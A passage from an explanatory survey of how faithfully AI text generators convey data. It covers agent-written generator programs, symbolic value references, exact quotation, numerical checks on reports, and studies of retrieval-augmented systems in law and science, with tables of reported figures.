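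Even the human-written texts are imperfect models. In the *Proceedings of the 18th International Natural Language Generation Conference* (2025), Sedoc, Mille and colleagues report human ratings of WebNLG texts on a seven-point scale. On whether a text contained only information from the data, the human-written texts averaged 5.05 and a later version of Lapalme's program averaged 5.41.

### Five agents and a set of tests

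Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, did without human texts. Their method starts from a collection of triples and divides the programming among five agents, each with its own instructions:

1. The test engineer lists every relation in the data and invents sets of triples as tests, until at least three tests cover each relation.
2. The architect lists the functions the program needs and what each should do, but writes no code.
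3. The engineer writes the functions one by one.
4. The evaluator runs the program on the tests and asks a language model whether each text states all the facts and nothing else. It stops after five failures.
5. The code analyst compares the failures with the design and the code. It then either tells the engineer which functions to rewrite or asks the architect for a new design.

The last steps repeat until the program passes every test or the process reaches its limit of 10 rounds for GPT-4.1 and 25 for the other models. Lango and Dušek ran the whole process three times and kept the program that passed the most tests.

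For example, suppose a test contains (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810), and the first version of the program writes "Chopin was born in Poland." The evaluator marks this as incorrect because the year is missing. The code analyst identifies the function responsible, and the engineer rewrites it, perhaps like this:

```python
def describe_birth(person, facts):
    text = person + " was born"
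    if "birth year" in facts:
        text += " in " + facts["birth year"]
    if "birthplace" in facts:
        text += " in " + facts["birthplace"]
    return text + "."
```

The output is now "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland." The function contains no information about Chopin and copies whatever year the data give. It also has no line for a place of death, so if the data included one, the function would omit it without warning.

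The real programs averaged 168 lines. They typically grouped the triples by subject, turned each group into a clause and refined it into a sentence. Sixteen of them, one per topic, covered the same data as the earlier study's 110,000 rules.

### No additions in 100 outputs

Six experts checked 100 outputs from each of three systems: the programs GPT-4.1 had written, Llama 3.3 70B writing directly from a prompt, and BART, a smaller neural model trained on WebNLG's human texts. Minor additions were faults such as a misspelt name.

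| Outputs with | GPT-4.1's programs | Prompted Llama 3.3 | Trained BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major additions | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Minor additions | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| Omissions | 6% | 6% | 25% |
| Awkward or ungrammatical text | 19% | 22% | 20% |

The programs omitted facts as often as the prompted model did, so they did not avoid additions by saying less. The 100 outputs checked contained no additions, but the true rate could still be around 3%. At that rate, a random sample of 100 outputs would contain none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

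A program's errors are also unevenly spread. A faulty line may produce an error every time it runs, but a random sample of outputs may miss it if the line handles a rare relation. Checking a few outputs for every relation would be a better test of a program than checking 100 at random.

The comparison also varies both the method and the model, because GPT-4.1 wrote the programs and Llama 3.3 wrote the direct texts. Automatic tests allow a fairer comparison because they included programs written by Llama 3.3. A language model judged that 4.9% of those programs' WebNLG outputs contained additions, against 4.4% when Llama 3.3 wrote directly. The programs also omitted facts more often, in 12.6% of outputs against 8.0%. When the same model wrote both the programs and the direct texts, using a program did not improve accuracy on ordinary facts.

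A better model is easier to afford when it only has to write the program once. The programs GPT-4.1 wrote produced all the texts for the WebNLG test in 7 seconds on a CPU, while prompting Llama 3.3 took 6,360 seconds, nearly two hours, on a GPU. Someone who needs thousands of texts a day could pay for the strongest available model during development and then pay almost nothing to run the program.

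### Swapped and invented names

A program like the one for Chopin should work equally well whether its facts are true or false, but a language model may not, because it also has parametric knowledge. *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023) introduced a way to test this with three versions of the same data. The factual version might give Barack Obama's birth year as 1961. The counterfactual version swaps in another real name, so that Lady Gaga was born in 1961, which contradicts what the model has learned. The fictional version uses invented names and values that the model can't have learned anything about, such as Wonyer Lator, born in 4397.

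Lango and Dušek used data of this kind from the 2024 shared task of GEM, a research initiative on evaluating text generators. Llama 3.3 judged how many outputs contained additions:

| Data | Prompted Llama 3.3 | GPT-4.1's programs | Llama 3.3's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Counterfactual | 20.9% | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Fictional | 1.8% | 3.6% | 6.5% |

The prompted model did slightly better than the programs on factual and fictional data but much worse on counterfactual data. It had trouble only when it had probably learned something different about the same name, which suggests that parametric knowledge got into its texts. For example, if the data gives Lady Gaga's birth year as 1961, a program copies that year, but a model that corrects it to 1986 makes an addition. If strange input had been the problem, the fictional names should have caused trouble too.

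The programs' rates also rose on counterfactual data, although the programs cannot recognise names. Swapping names at random can produce nonsense, such as a person who took part in a sporting event five years before being born, and the resulting sentences may be hard to judge. The judge also had its own parametric knowledge and may have marked some faithful sentences as additions because they were false. These problems could also account for part of the prompted model's 20.9%. But the rate for GPT-4.1's programs rose by only 3.5 percentage points, compared with 18.2 for the prompted model, so these problems probably don't explain most of the difference.

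Newer models seem much less prone to this. In 2026, Kochelka and colleagues found almost no loss of faithfulness on false facts (see the basketball section), though the result depended on the judge. In texts from the two largest models, DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged unsupported information in 3.2% of cases where the models had classified the input as factual and 10.7% where they had classified it as counterfactual. Kimi K3, the more reliable judge, flagged 0.6% and 0.7%. Lango and Dušek had only Llama 3.3's judgments for the counterfactual data, so the size of the effect they found is uncertain.

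The data still occasionally conflicts with what a model has learned. Llama 4 Scout rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the Czech singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. Kochelka and colleagues also tried telling the models to treat the data as authoritative and not to correct it, but this made almost no difference to the scores. Retrieved passages can cause the same conflict.

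Human ratings from the GEM task support the basic pattern. On counterfactual data, ratings for whether texts contained only information from the input fell by between 0.28 and 0.57 points for the five systems that used language models, but by only 0.08 for Lapalme's rules, from 5.27 to 5.19. Two of the five still averaged higher than the rules on counterfactual data. Sedoc and colleagues think the clumsy wording of the rule-based texts may also have lowered their accuracy ratings.

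### From a word to a line of code

Lango and Dušek also tested whether people could understand and repair a program that GPT-4.1 had written. Two software engineers, one with two years of experience and one with more than ten, first studied the code. They then saw 25 inputs and outputs, with one word highlighted in each output, and had to name the line that produced it. The researchers checked each answer by deleting the line and running the program again, and counted the answer as correct if the word disappeared. The engineers were right every time and took 9.6 seconds on average.

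This check is stronger than asking a language model to explain its own text, because deleting the line shows that it caused the word to appear. The check does not show that the word is correct, but if the word is wrong, the engineer already knows which line to change. The developers of BT-Nurse similarly traced errors to bugs.

For the second task, the engineers received the outputs in which the experts had found omissions and changed the code to include the missing facts, without AI tools. They succeeded every time, almost always in under five minutes. In the earlier study, a programmer took an average of three minutes to correct each of five outputs with additions, and the automatic scores for the whole test did not fall afterwards.

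These repair times are encouraging, but each repair fixed a known fault in a short program or a single rule. We can infer less from them about the kind of maintenance that ended the use of SumTime-Mousam, where requests kept coming for years. A company could rerun the agents whenever its data changed, but the new program might also word other facts differently, and someone would have to check those too.

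### New relations and unfamiliar dates

The finished programs can handle only relations they have rules for. Lapalme's hand-written rules have the same weakness. In the GEM ratings, their average score for stating all the information was 5.72 on familiar kinds of data and 5.42 on new ones. A language model can usually produce a plausible wording for a relation it has never seen in that form. The agents need only a list of the new relations and some example triples to write another program, but someone has to notice that the relations are new.

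The generated programs can also crash when the data format changes. They ran without errors on WebNLG, but some failed on the GEM data because the dates had a different format. A crash is easier to notice than a missing rule, which may only make the text shorter, but neither is acceptable in a service that has to deliver 150 forecasts a day.

The programs' language was also weaker, at least according to the automatic judge. On GEM's factual data, it rated 73% of the texts from GPT-4.1's programs as grammatical, compared with 98% of the prompted model's texts. On counterfactual data, the figures were 52% and 82%. The experts who read the WebNLG texts saw little difference in fluency, so the programs' language may be weaker mainly on unfamiliar data.

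One remedy is to have a language model polish the finished text. In *DCU-NLG-Small at the GEM'24 Data-to-Text Task*, Mille, Sabry and Belz (2024) passed the output of a rule-based generator through T5, a small language model. In the GEM ratings across all the English data, their texts scored higher on average than Lapalme's for grammar (5.09 against 4.44) but lower for containing only information from the input (4.31 against 5.24). The two systems used different rules, and a newer model would probably paraphrase more accurately. Still, polishing gives a language model a chance to change facts that the rules got right. Alternatively, the model can write the sentences and software can fill in the values.

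Having a model write code once, then reusing that code, has spread beyond text generation. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a model write the code for a business process. The code goes through four stages of checks, then runs without the model deciding what happens next. It can still call a model for narrow tasks such as extracting fields from a document. On one such task, the code and a model working directly both identified key fields with 80.0% accuracy.

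*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim for programs that analyse data. It argues that validated code runs without hallucinations, and that any remaining error is a programming error that someone can find and fix. Running validated code does avoid the errors that a model would make afresh on each run. But the 13% of outputs with major additions came from code that had passed its tests, and a false statement still misleads the reader when a bug caused it. Faithfulness depends heavily on the validation, and in Lango and Dušek's method language models wrote the tests, wrote the code and judged the results, so a program would pass if they all misunderstood a relation in the same way.

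The tests would also be much harder to write for a generator that has to select its content. On WebNLG, the evaluator can find an omission by checking whether every triple appears in the text. For an intensive care summary, the test engineer would first have to know which readings a nurse needs. BT-45's developers had advice from medical experts and still gave sensor faults too little importance. Agents that made the same mistake could write a program that passed all its tests but never mentioned a loose probe.

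## Text with values filled in from the data by software

In a compromise between a generator program and a language model that writes everything itself, the model writes the sentences and software fills in the values. Wherever a number or name should go, the model writes a symbolic reference, which points to a field in the data, and software replaces the reference with the field's contents.

Some recent models still copy numbers badly enough to make it worthwhile to have software fill them in. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) examines two models fine-tuned on financial text, which inserted memorised figures whatever the input. One put "USD 1011 million" in half of its outputs, and growth of 142% in a source came out as 11–14%. The base model never produced any of the memorised figures. A model that only points to the growth field can't turn 142 into 14, because software writes the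 number.

### References in place of numbers

In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) called this approach symbolically grounded generation (SymGen). They gave a model the data in JSON and asked it to write field names in braces where the values belonged. A parser then filled in the values. Readers could hover over a number in the finished text to see which field it came from. Hand-written templates have worked in a similar way since the 1980s, but here the model writes a new template for every text.

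The experiments used two kinds of prompt. With the direct prompt, the model writes the text and the references together. With the indirect prompt, it first writes ordinary text and then rewrites it with references. The indirect prompt should preserve the quality of the prose, but it needs about twice as much output. It was also too hard for GPT-3.5, which often skipped the first step, so it was used only with GPT-4.

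The first experiments compared both variants with ordinary text from the same model. When GPT-4 wrote biographies of fictional subjects after seeing two examples, ordinary text had a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human-written text) of 32.4, compared with 36.8 for the direct variant and 37.6 for the indirect one. On 100 RotoWire basketball games, with one example, ordinary text scored 9.1, the direct variant 7.0 and the indirect variant 8.3. These scores suggest that the references did little harm to the wording, but overlap with a human text is a poor measure of accuracy.

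A test with obituaries of scientists came closer to measuring accuracy. GPT-3.5 wrote the obituaries, some from counterfactual data, and then answered questions from the finished texts. Without examples, 71.8% of the answers matched the data when the text had references and 69.1% when it did not. With two examples, 78.6% matched with references and 79.3% without. The scores combine factual and counterfactual data, so we can't tell from them whether references helped most where the data contradicted the model's training.

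References did more harm when the model had to reason about the values. Another test used 32 questions about company data, such as which of two companies had the larger market value. Without examples, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers in ordinary text but only 21 with direct references. GPT-4 gave 30 in ordinary text, 28 with direct references and 29 with indirect ones. Many of the failures were syntax errors. These often involved a field called 50DayMovingAverage, probably because the templating language does not accept names that start with a digit. Models have become much better at writing code since 2023, so such errors are presumably much rarer now.

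### Do the references help people check?

A reference can point to the wrong player's field and still produce the right number, for example when two players both scored 12 points. Three of the researchers therefore judged the references in reports on 20 basketball games, and found over 99.5% of them correct for both models. Linking values in the finished text to matching values in the data was correct less than half the time, because the same small numbers appear many times in a box score. The 99.5% figure excludes any numbers the models typed as plain text.

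Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online to test whether references make checking easier. They made three faulty versions of each of five correct game reports by swapping one reference for another whose value differed by at most two. Each participant judged four reports, two with the hover feature and two without, and each report had an even chance of containing an error. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers.

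Participants took 1.98 minutes per report with the hover feature and 2.50 without it, about 20% less time. They also felt slightly more confident with the feature (4.63 against 4.44 on a five-point scale), but they were no more likely to judge the report correctly. This is a little surprising, because every planted error was a reference to the wrong field, which the hover text reveals. None of the errors was in the words around the numbers, where the feature would not have helped.

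### "Beat" is a claim about two fields

Suppose the Hawks lost at home to the Lakers by 119 points to 134, and a model writes:

`The Hawks scored {home.points} and beat the Lakers, who scored {away.points}.`

The software produces "The Hawks scored 119 and beat the Lakers, who scored 134." It copies both numbers correctly, but "beat" is false. The verb should depend on which score is higher, but nothing in the software links it to the scores.

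A model given the box score should get this right, and a current one nearly always would. But references may make the mistake more likely. In the finance test, GPT-3.5 sometimes referred to the correct figures for several companies and then named the wrong company as the highest. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that the model had more trouble comparing the values when its text contained only field names. The indirect variant should reduce this problem, because the first draft contains the actual numbers.

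A rule can choose the verb instead:

```python
def result(own, other):
    if own > other:
        return "beat"
    if own < other:
        return "lost to"
    raise ValueError("level scores: is the game over?")
```

The model now writes:

`The Hawks scored {home.points} and {result(home.points, away.points)} the Lakers, who scored {away.points}.`

The result is "The Hawks scored 119 and lost to the Lakers, who scored 134." A basketball game can't end in a tie, so if the scores are equal, the function stops instead of picking a word.

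*AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (2026) describes a prototype in which a language model writes code to link a document's wording to its data. The prototype's ready-made functions, including `growShrink` and `trendWord`, are data-to-word rules like the ones SumTime-Mousam used for times of day. A fixed set of functions keeps a word's meaning the same throughout the document. "Beat" is an easy case, but for "narrowly beat" someone has to decide how many points count as narrow, and the prototype does not yet cover graded adjectives of this kind.

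### What the software guarantees

The software guarantees that each inserted value is the value of the field the model named. Every text in this table meets that guarantee:

| Text | What is wrong | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| "The Hawks scored 134." | The model pointed to the Lakers' field | Copied that field correctly |
| "The Hawks scored 119 and beat the Lakers, who scored 134." | The verb is false | Copied both fields correctly |
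| "The Hawks scored 119 points at home." | The reader doesn't learn that they lost | Copied the field correctly |
| "The Lakers scored 143." | Someone typed 143 into the database instead of 134 | Copied the typing error |

The last text is faithful but false. The third has an addition rate of zero, but it omits the fact that most readers want.

The guarantee also doesn't cover figures the model writes itself. Software could reject any draft with digits outside a reference, but this would miss phrases like "fifteen points behind" or "doubled their lead".

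References do help when a value is missing. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models inputs that could not answer the question, such as a popular post with no visible replies. When no answer was required, one model pointed out 98% of the time that there was no reply data. When it had to fill in a field for the sentiment of the replies, it invented a value in all 40 trials. In SymGen, the model doesn't fill in the value itself, so a reference to missing data appears in the text as "undefined", which looks bad but will be noticed by a reader or a simple check.

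### Quotations copied by software

The same idea works when the source is a document instead of a table. The software copies a passage, and the model writes only the text around it. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, used this method to answer questions about hospital patients. Their system selected relevant sentences from the patient's notes, used a language model to draft a template for the answer, and inserted the sentences into it unchanged.

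Their own example has the same fault as the Hawks sentence. The template begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and three sentences from the notes follow. The first mentions a ruptured aneurysm, which is the reason for the operation. The third mentions that the wound is healing well, which can't be a reason for an operation that came before it. Every quotation is exact, but the template turns the third into a false claim. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the model's framing may introduce errors. They also had to keep answers under 75 words, so a model shortened the longer ones, which were then no longer exact quotations.

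Other systems let the model write the quotation itself, but models do not always copy the source exactly. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked three small open models to put quoted evidence in square brackets. On average, between 64% and 87% of the quotations appeared word for word in the source, depending on the model. The lowest rate was 37%, for one model on a set of medical questions. Some of the changes were small, such as "anyone in the general public" for "anyone", but even small changes can matter in aircraft maintenance, which motivated the project, because staff have to follow the approved wording.

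Their remedy uses software to restrict the model as it writes. Once the model opens a bracket, it can produce only tokens (words or other short pieces of text) that continue an exact passage from the source or close the bracket. This raised the share of exact quotations to at least 98% for every model and dataset. Most of the remaining failures seem to have occurred when the model produced the bracket and the next letter as a single token, so the software did not detect the start of a quotation.

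Making the quotations exact had much less effect on whether they were the right ones. For one model, the share that matched the expected answer went from 32.8% to 32.6%, and for another from 24.1% to 28.4%. An exact quotation can even reverse the meaning of its source, as when "open the valve" is quoted from a manual that says "Do not open the valve".

When a model writes no prose of its own, the only remaining problem is selecting the right text. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a search system for research papers that answers only with passages copied from them. They call it hallucination-free, and it can't add words of its own. For a test, they took 100 sections of papers that the system had retrieved for 20 queries and marked the text relevant to each query. About 65% of the words their best model selected were relevant, but it found only 45% of the relevant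 words. Mistral Small, a general-purpose language model, found 73% when its prompt encouraged it to select more text, but only 34% of what it selected was relevant.

These figures don't imply that the systems missed half of what a reader needed. Even the researchers, who work in the field, found it hard to decide which sentences were relevant, and they did not measure how far two people would agree. Still, an answer made entirely of quotations can leave out much of the relevant material, and a reader who sees only the quotations can't tell.

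### Refusing to release a report

Software can also check the numbers after the model has written them. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, propose this for tool-backed systems that help run electricity networks. A trusted tool, such as an optimiser or a power-flow simulator, does the calculation, and the model explains the result. They measure numerical faithfulness as:

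numerical faithfulness = reported numbers that match the verified tool value / all reported numbers

A number matches if it is within a tolerance set for that quantity, such as 1% for the power flowing through a line or one cent for a cost. For example, Rojas and colleagues asked GPT-4o, without tools, for four figures about a small electrical circuit. Three were right, but the model gave the reactive power as 100 when its other answers implied 154.7. If a tool had supplied the correct values, the score would have been 3/4.

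This report scored 75%, so under their design rule the system must not release it. A verification step checks every number against the tool's output, and checks that output against physical limits, such as the maximum load at a charging site. If any check fails, the system can retry a limited number of times, after which it must report what failed instead of giving figures. This also guards against a model that makes up values after a tool has failed.

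Rojas and colleagues tested this design on schedules for charging electric cars, using 20 days of data from a site in California. When GPT-4o wrote the schedules itself, an average of 209 kWh of the requested energy went undelivered each day. When it called an optimiser, the figure was 28 kWh, the same as when the researchers ran the optimiser directly. They point out that the agent was bound to match the optimiser if nothing went wrong, so the useful finding is that the model passed on the requests and results without introducing an error on any of the 20 days.

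The formula counts only the numbers in the report, so, like the addition rate, it misses what the report leaves out. On average, the optimiser's schedules cost $100.83 a day and had a peak load of 47.35 kW, but only 71% of charging sessions got all the energy they had asked for. A report that gave only the cost and the peak would score 100%, even though it left out the charging shortfall. The false Hawks sentence would also score 100%.

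Rojas and colleagues define a trusted tool as one whose assumptions are explicit and whose output engineers can check, though it can still be wrong. Some quantities have no such tool. When the researchers had language models forecast wind power directly, software could check only that a forecast had 288 values, each between 0 and 1,500 kW. One forecast passed these checks but had an average error of 190 kW.

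Withholding a whole report because of one bad number may be right for a power grid but too strict elsewhere. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a milder alternative developed at the World Bank. The model writes each number with the identifier of a data point, and the display software compares the number with that data point. The software marks numbers that match, adds a warning to those that don't match, and leaves numbers without an identifier unmarked. The identifier specifies which value the number should match. A checker that only looked for 119 and 134 somewhere in the data would accept a report that had swapped the two teams' scores.

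### Rounded, converted and calculated figures

Exact matching rejects many numbers that people would call correct. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database listed Philippine economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the software flagged it. A release check this strict would block almost every readable economic report.

Solatorio therefore allows looser policies, but these are hard to specify well. One policy rounds both the model's number and the source value, and accepts the number if the results are equal. With rounding to whole numbers, it rightly accepts "6%" for a source value of 5.7%, but as written it also accepts "6.4%", which rounds to 6. Rounding only the source value and requiring the model's number to equal the result would be better. Another policy allows for words such as "thousand" but requires an exact match after multiplying. By that rule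 alone, "361.75 billion" fails for a source value of 361,751,145,451.597, because the model has both changed the scale and rounded.

A number check that allows a tolerance can miss errors near a limit. Rojas and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.001 for voltages, on a scale where the usual upper limit is 1.05. If the simulator gives 1.0504, a report of "1.050, which is within the limit" passes the check even though the voltage is over the limit. Software should compare the unrounded value with the limit and choose the wording from the result, as with "beat".

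Unit conversion needs a rule for each kind of quantity as well as each unit. A temperature of 10°C is 50°F, but a rise of 10°C is a rise of 18°F. A checker that uses only the first conversion would reject a correct report of an 18°F rise and accept an incorrect report of a 50°F rise.

Calculated figures, such as a half-time score or a percentage change, have no matching field in the data. Solatorio leaves them to future work. SymGen lets the model write a formula instead of a single field, so a half-time score becomes `{home.q1 + home.q2}` and the software does the addition. On a set of school maths problems with very large numbers, GPT-4 got 75% right this way, compared with 64% when it did the arithmetic in words. The software guarantees correct arithmetic, but the model can still choose the wrong formula. In one case it added 1 to values for no good reason, but the mistake was visible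 in the formula.

Correctly rounded figures can look inconsistent. If sales rise from 1.44 to 1.56 million, the increase is 0.12 million. If the software rounds each figure to one decimal place, the text will read "sales rose by 0.1 million, from 1.4 to 1.6 million". All three figures pass the check, but a reader who subtracts will think that one of them is wrong.

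## Answers built on retrieved documents

Software can copy a number from a table because the model names the field, but the answer to a question about a collection of documents usually has no such field. An employee who asks whether unused leave carries over to next year may need a rule from the staff handbook, an exception from a later memo and a definition from a third document. In a RAG system, the search largely determines what the answer can contain.

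### The search as document planner

Sivaprasad, Sundararajan and Howcroft (2026), in *RAG as a collapsed NLG pipeline*, argue that RAG collapses the stages of the older generators and then partly rebuilds them. They compare three of the stages with SumTime-Mousam, roughly as follows:

| Stage | SumTime-Mousam | RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Document planning | Segmentation selects the wind changes, and the text gives them in order of time | Software retrieves and ranks passages, and the prompt guides how the answer uses them |
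| Microplanning | Rules choose the verb and the time phrase | The prompt sets the style, and the model chooses the words |
| Realisation | Rules produce the grammar | The model writes the sentences |

They leave out signal analysis and data interpretation because they think a search index resembles the collection of facts that those stages produce.

Retrieval is the part of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) that compares best with a rule-based data-to-text system. Like a document planner, it selects a small part of a large body of material. Anything it leaves out can reach the answer only through what the model learned in training. A developer can also read the retrieved passages, which makes RAG easier to inspect than an end-to-end network.

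The comparison with rule-based systems works less well in other respects. SumTime-Mousam's rules selected facts for one kind of text, but a RAG index is built before anyone asks a question and has to serve every question that follows. The relevance score that ranks the passages measures how well each one matches the question, not whether it is true or still in force, so last year's leave policy may score as well as this year's.

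Wording and content are also harder to separate in a language model. SumTime-Mousam's developers could replace "by evening" with another phrase without changing which wind speeds the program reported. Telling a language model to be brief may shorten its sentences, but it may also make the model drop the exception in the memo.

Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that the search and the prompt leave the model to handle fluent writing. This seems to understate the model's role in selecting content. A retrieved passage usually contains more facts than the answer needs, so the model has to choose among them. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, as its authors acknowledge, so it doesn't show how often each part fails.

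### Eight facts found, six stated

Suppose a good answer requires 10 facts. The search finds passages containing 8 of them, and the model states 6 of those 8.

coverage = share of required facts retrieved × share of those stated = 8/10 × 6/8 = 6/10

Coverage is 60%, although the passages may support every statement in the answer. Of the four missing facts, the search did not find two and the model left out the other two. Coverage would rise to 80% if the model stated everything it received, but only to 75% if the search were perfect and the model still stated three quarters of what it received.

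Someone with a list of the required facts could compare the answer with the retrieved passages and find the two facts that the model dropped. The other two are missing from the passages, so a reader without the list would not know from reading them that those facts exist. The model might still supply one of the missing facts from its parametric knowledge, but it would be adding to what was retrieved.

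The two shares may also affect each other. A wider search might retrieve all 10 facts, but with so much other text that the model includes only 5 in its answer.

### Tracing 377 wrong answers

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, measured how often each stage fails. They built a RAG system like those that companies use and had it answer 3,108 English questions about documents in fields such as finance, law and medicine. A language model marked 832 answers as wrong. The researchers examined 406 of these by hand, confirmed that 377 were wrong, and identified the earliest stage at fault:

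| Stage | Typical fault | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Software cuts a document in a place that separates a fact from its context | 77 | 20% |
| Retrieval | The search misses a relevant passage | 161 | 43% |
| Reranking | A second ranking discards a passage that the search had found | 46 | 12% |
| Generation | The model misuses the passages it receives | 93 | 25% |

Three quarters of the errors began before the model wrote anything. One question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer said only "the country", because the name was in an earlier chunk, and the search ranked that passage too low. In a rule-based generator's table, the name and the fact would normally be in the same row.

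Another question was which of two defendants had received the longer prison term. The search found both terms, but the reranking step discarded the passage about H. Price, who got eight years. The model answered that G. Torres had the longer term, four years, even though it added that the context did not mention Price's.

Leung and colleagues also built an automatic classifier, which identified fabricated content as the main fault in only 34 of the 832 answers. They suggest that hallucination gets too much attention compared with chunking and retrieval. The number is low partly because, when the search misses a passage and the model fabricates an answer, they count the error as a retrieval failure, even though a model less prone to fabrication would have declined to answer. The classifier also agreed with the human annotators about which stage caused the error in only 58% of cases.

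The classification was still useful for deciding what to fix. The researchers changed the software to split documents at sentence boundaries and pass more chunks to the model, and the number of wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. Errors that the classifier attributed to generation rose from 272 to 288, and incomplete answers within that group rose from 17 to 26. Some questions that had failed at the search stage probably now reached the generation stage and failed there.

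### Scientists check answers about their own papers

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied what experts notice when they read such answers. They first analysed 68 answers about papers that two of them had written, and used this analysis to build a scheme of 20 error patterns in seven categories, including incorrect answers, incomplete answers, hallucinations and misread questions. Ten other scientists then each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. The scientists commented freely on the answers, then used a checklist from the scheme.

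The scheme separates incorrect answers from incomplete ones because they need different remedies. In one case, an expert asked how a team had tested its microphones before using them. The system correctly listed four measurements but left out details such as the calibration frequency and sound level, and the experts considered the answer misleading without them.

All ten scientists noticed incomplete answers without the checklist, and eight of them found an answer that missed the main point. They had an advantage because they had written the papers, much as the forecasters at Weathernews already knew the data. One worried that other readers would not know when the system had ignored an important section, and most people use a RAG system because they have not read the documents.

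Even among these experts, only one noticed invented citation details, such as false page numbers or authors, unaided. The checklist helped several more find them. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model now long out of date, so its error rate is weak evidence of how often current systems make errors. The finding about readers probably depends less on the model.

### Surveying the law of fifty states

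Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal research companies, sell AI tools that survey the law of every US state on a given subject. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested both companies' tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. They took the correct answers from a compilation that attorneys for the US Department of Labor spend more than six months preparing. They also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped develop.

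Precision and recall here refer to a tool's "yes" answers, so recall measures coverage.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best RAG system from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The two commercial tools had opposite faults. Westlaw AI answered yes so often that its precision was no better than that of a program that always answers yes. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions. When asked which states offer an alternative way to calculate eligibility for people with too little in past wages, it listed 19 states, of which 16 were right, but at least 39 states had such a rule. A lawyer who checked every entry would find the list mostly accurate and see no sign that more than half of the states were missing.

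How the researchers asked also affected the answers. On 24 questions, they compared asking about all the states with asking about only three. With the narrower request, Lexis+ AI gave a different answer to 12 of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. This suggests that the tool had access to many of the laws missing from the larger survey but did not select them. Westlaw AI limits a question to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that the other tools received, which may have lowered its score.

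The attorneys' compilation had gaps too. STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that the compilation contradicted, and when the researchers checked them against the statutes, 135 were correct. Counting these as correct raises STARA's accuracy to 92%, but the researchers did not fully correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so 83% is the fairer figure for comparison. For three of the questions, they checked the apparent false positives from all three tools and found that 7 of STARA's 9 were correct, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI. Gaps in the compilation therefore explain little of Westlaw AI's low precision.

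*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) was an earlier study of legal products and the first to assess such tools. It concentrated on false statements. On over 200 open-ended questions, Lexis+ AI gave incorrect information in more than 17% of cases and Westlaw's research assistant in more than 34%, according to *AI on Trial*, Stanford HAI's summary of the study. The tools tested were from May 2024, as LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) points out. These figures don't conflict with the later ones, because a tool can make few false statements and still miss most of the law.

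*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports a smaller trial in which experienced public defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which drew on a small set of relevant briefs. They found problems in 66% of the outputs. These included wrong references, missed legal nuance and incomplete answers, but also wordiness, so we can't tell from this figure how many answers would have misled anyone.

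Error rates also depend on whether one counts claims or whole answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. In answers about data protection, GPT-5 with a keyword search averaged 18 claims per answer and an unsupported-claim rate of 1.5%. Yet 20% of those answers contained at least one unsupported claim, which matters more to someone who relies on a whole answer.

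### Working links, unsupported sentences

RAG systems often attach citations so that readers can check their answers. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, then checked whether each link worked, was on topic and supported the claim it was cited for. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. But the share of cited claims that the pages supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who only glances at a cited page will usually see a relevant title, which may make an unsupported claim seem more reliable.

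The exact percentages depend heavily on the method. A language model judged whether the pages supported the claims. When several sentences came before a citation, the software applied the citation to all of them, so some may have been judged unfairly. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions another benchmark where citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and a third where the best system scored 65%.

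A failed citation also doesn't prove that a claim has no support. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) looked for support in everything the search had returned. Only 30–46% of the supported claims were supported by the citation right after them. Others were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer or by a search result that the model never cited.

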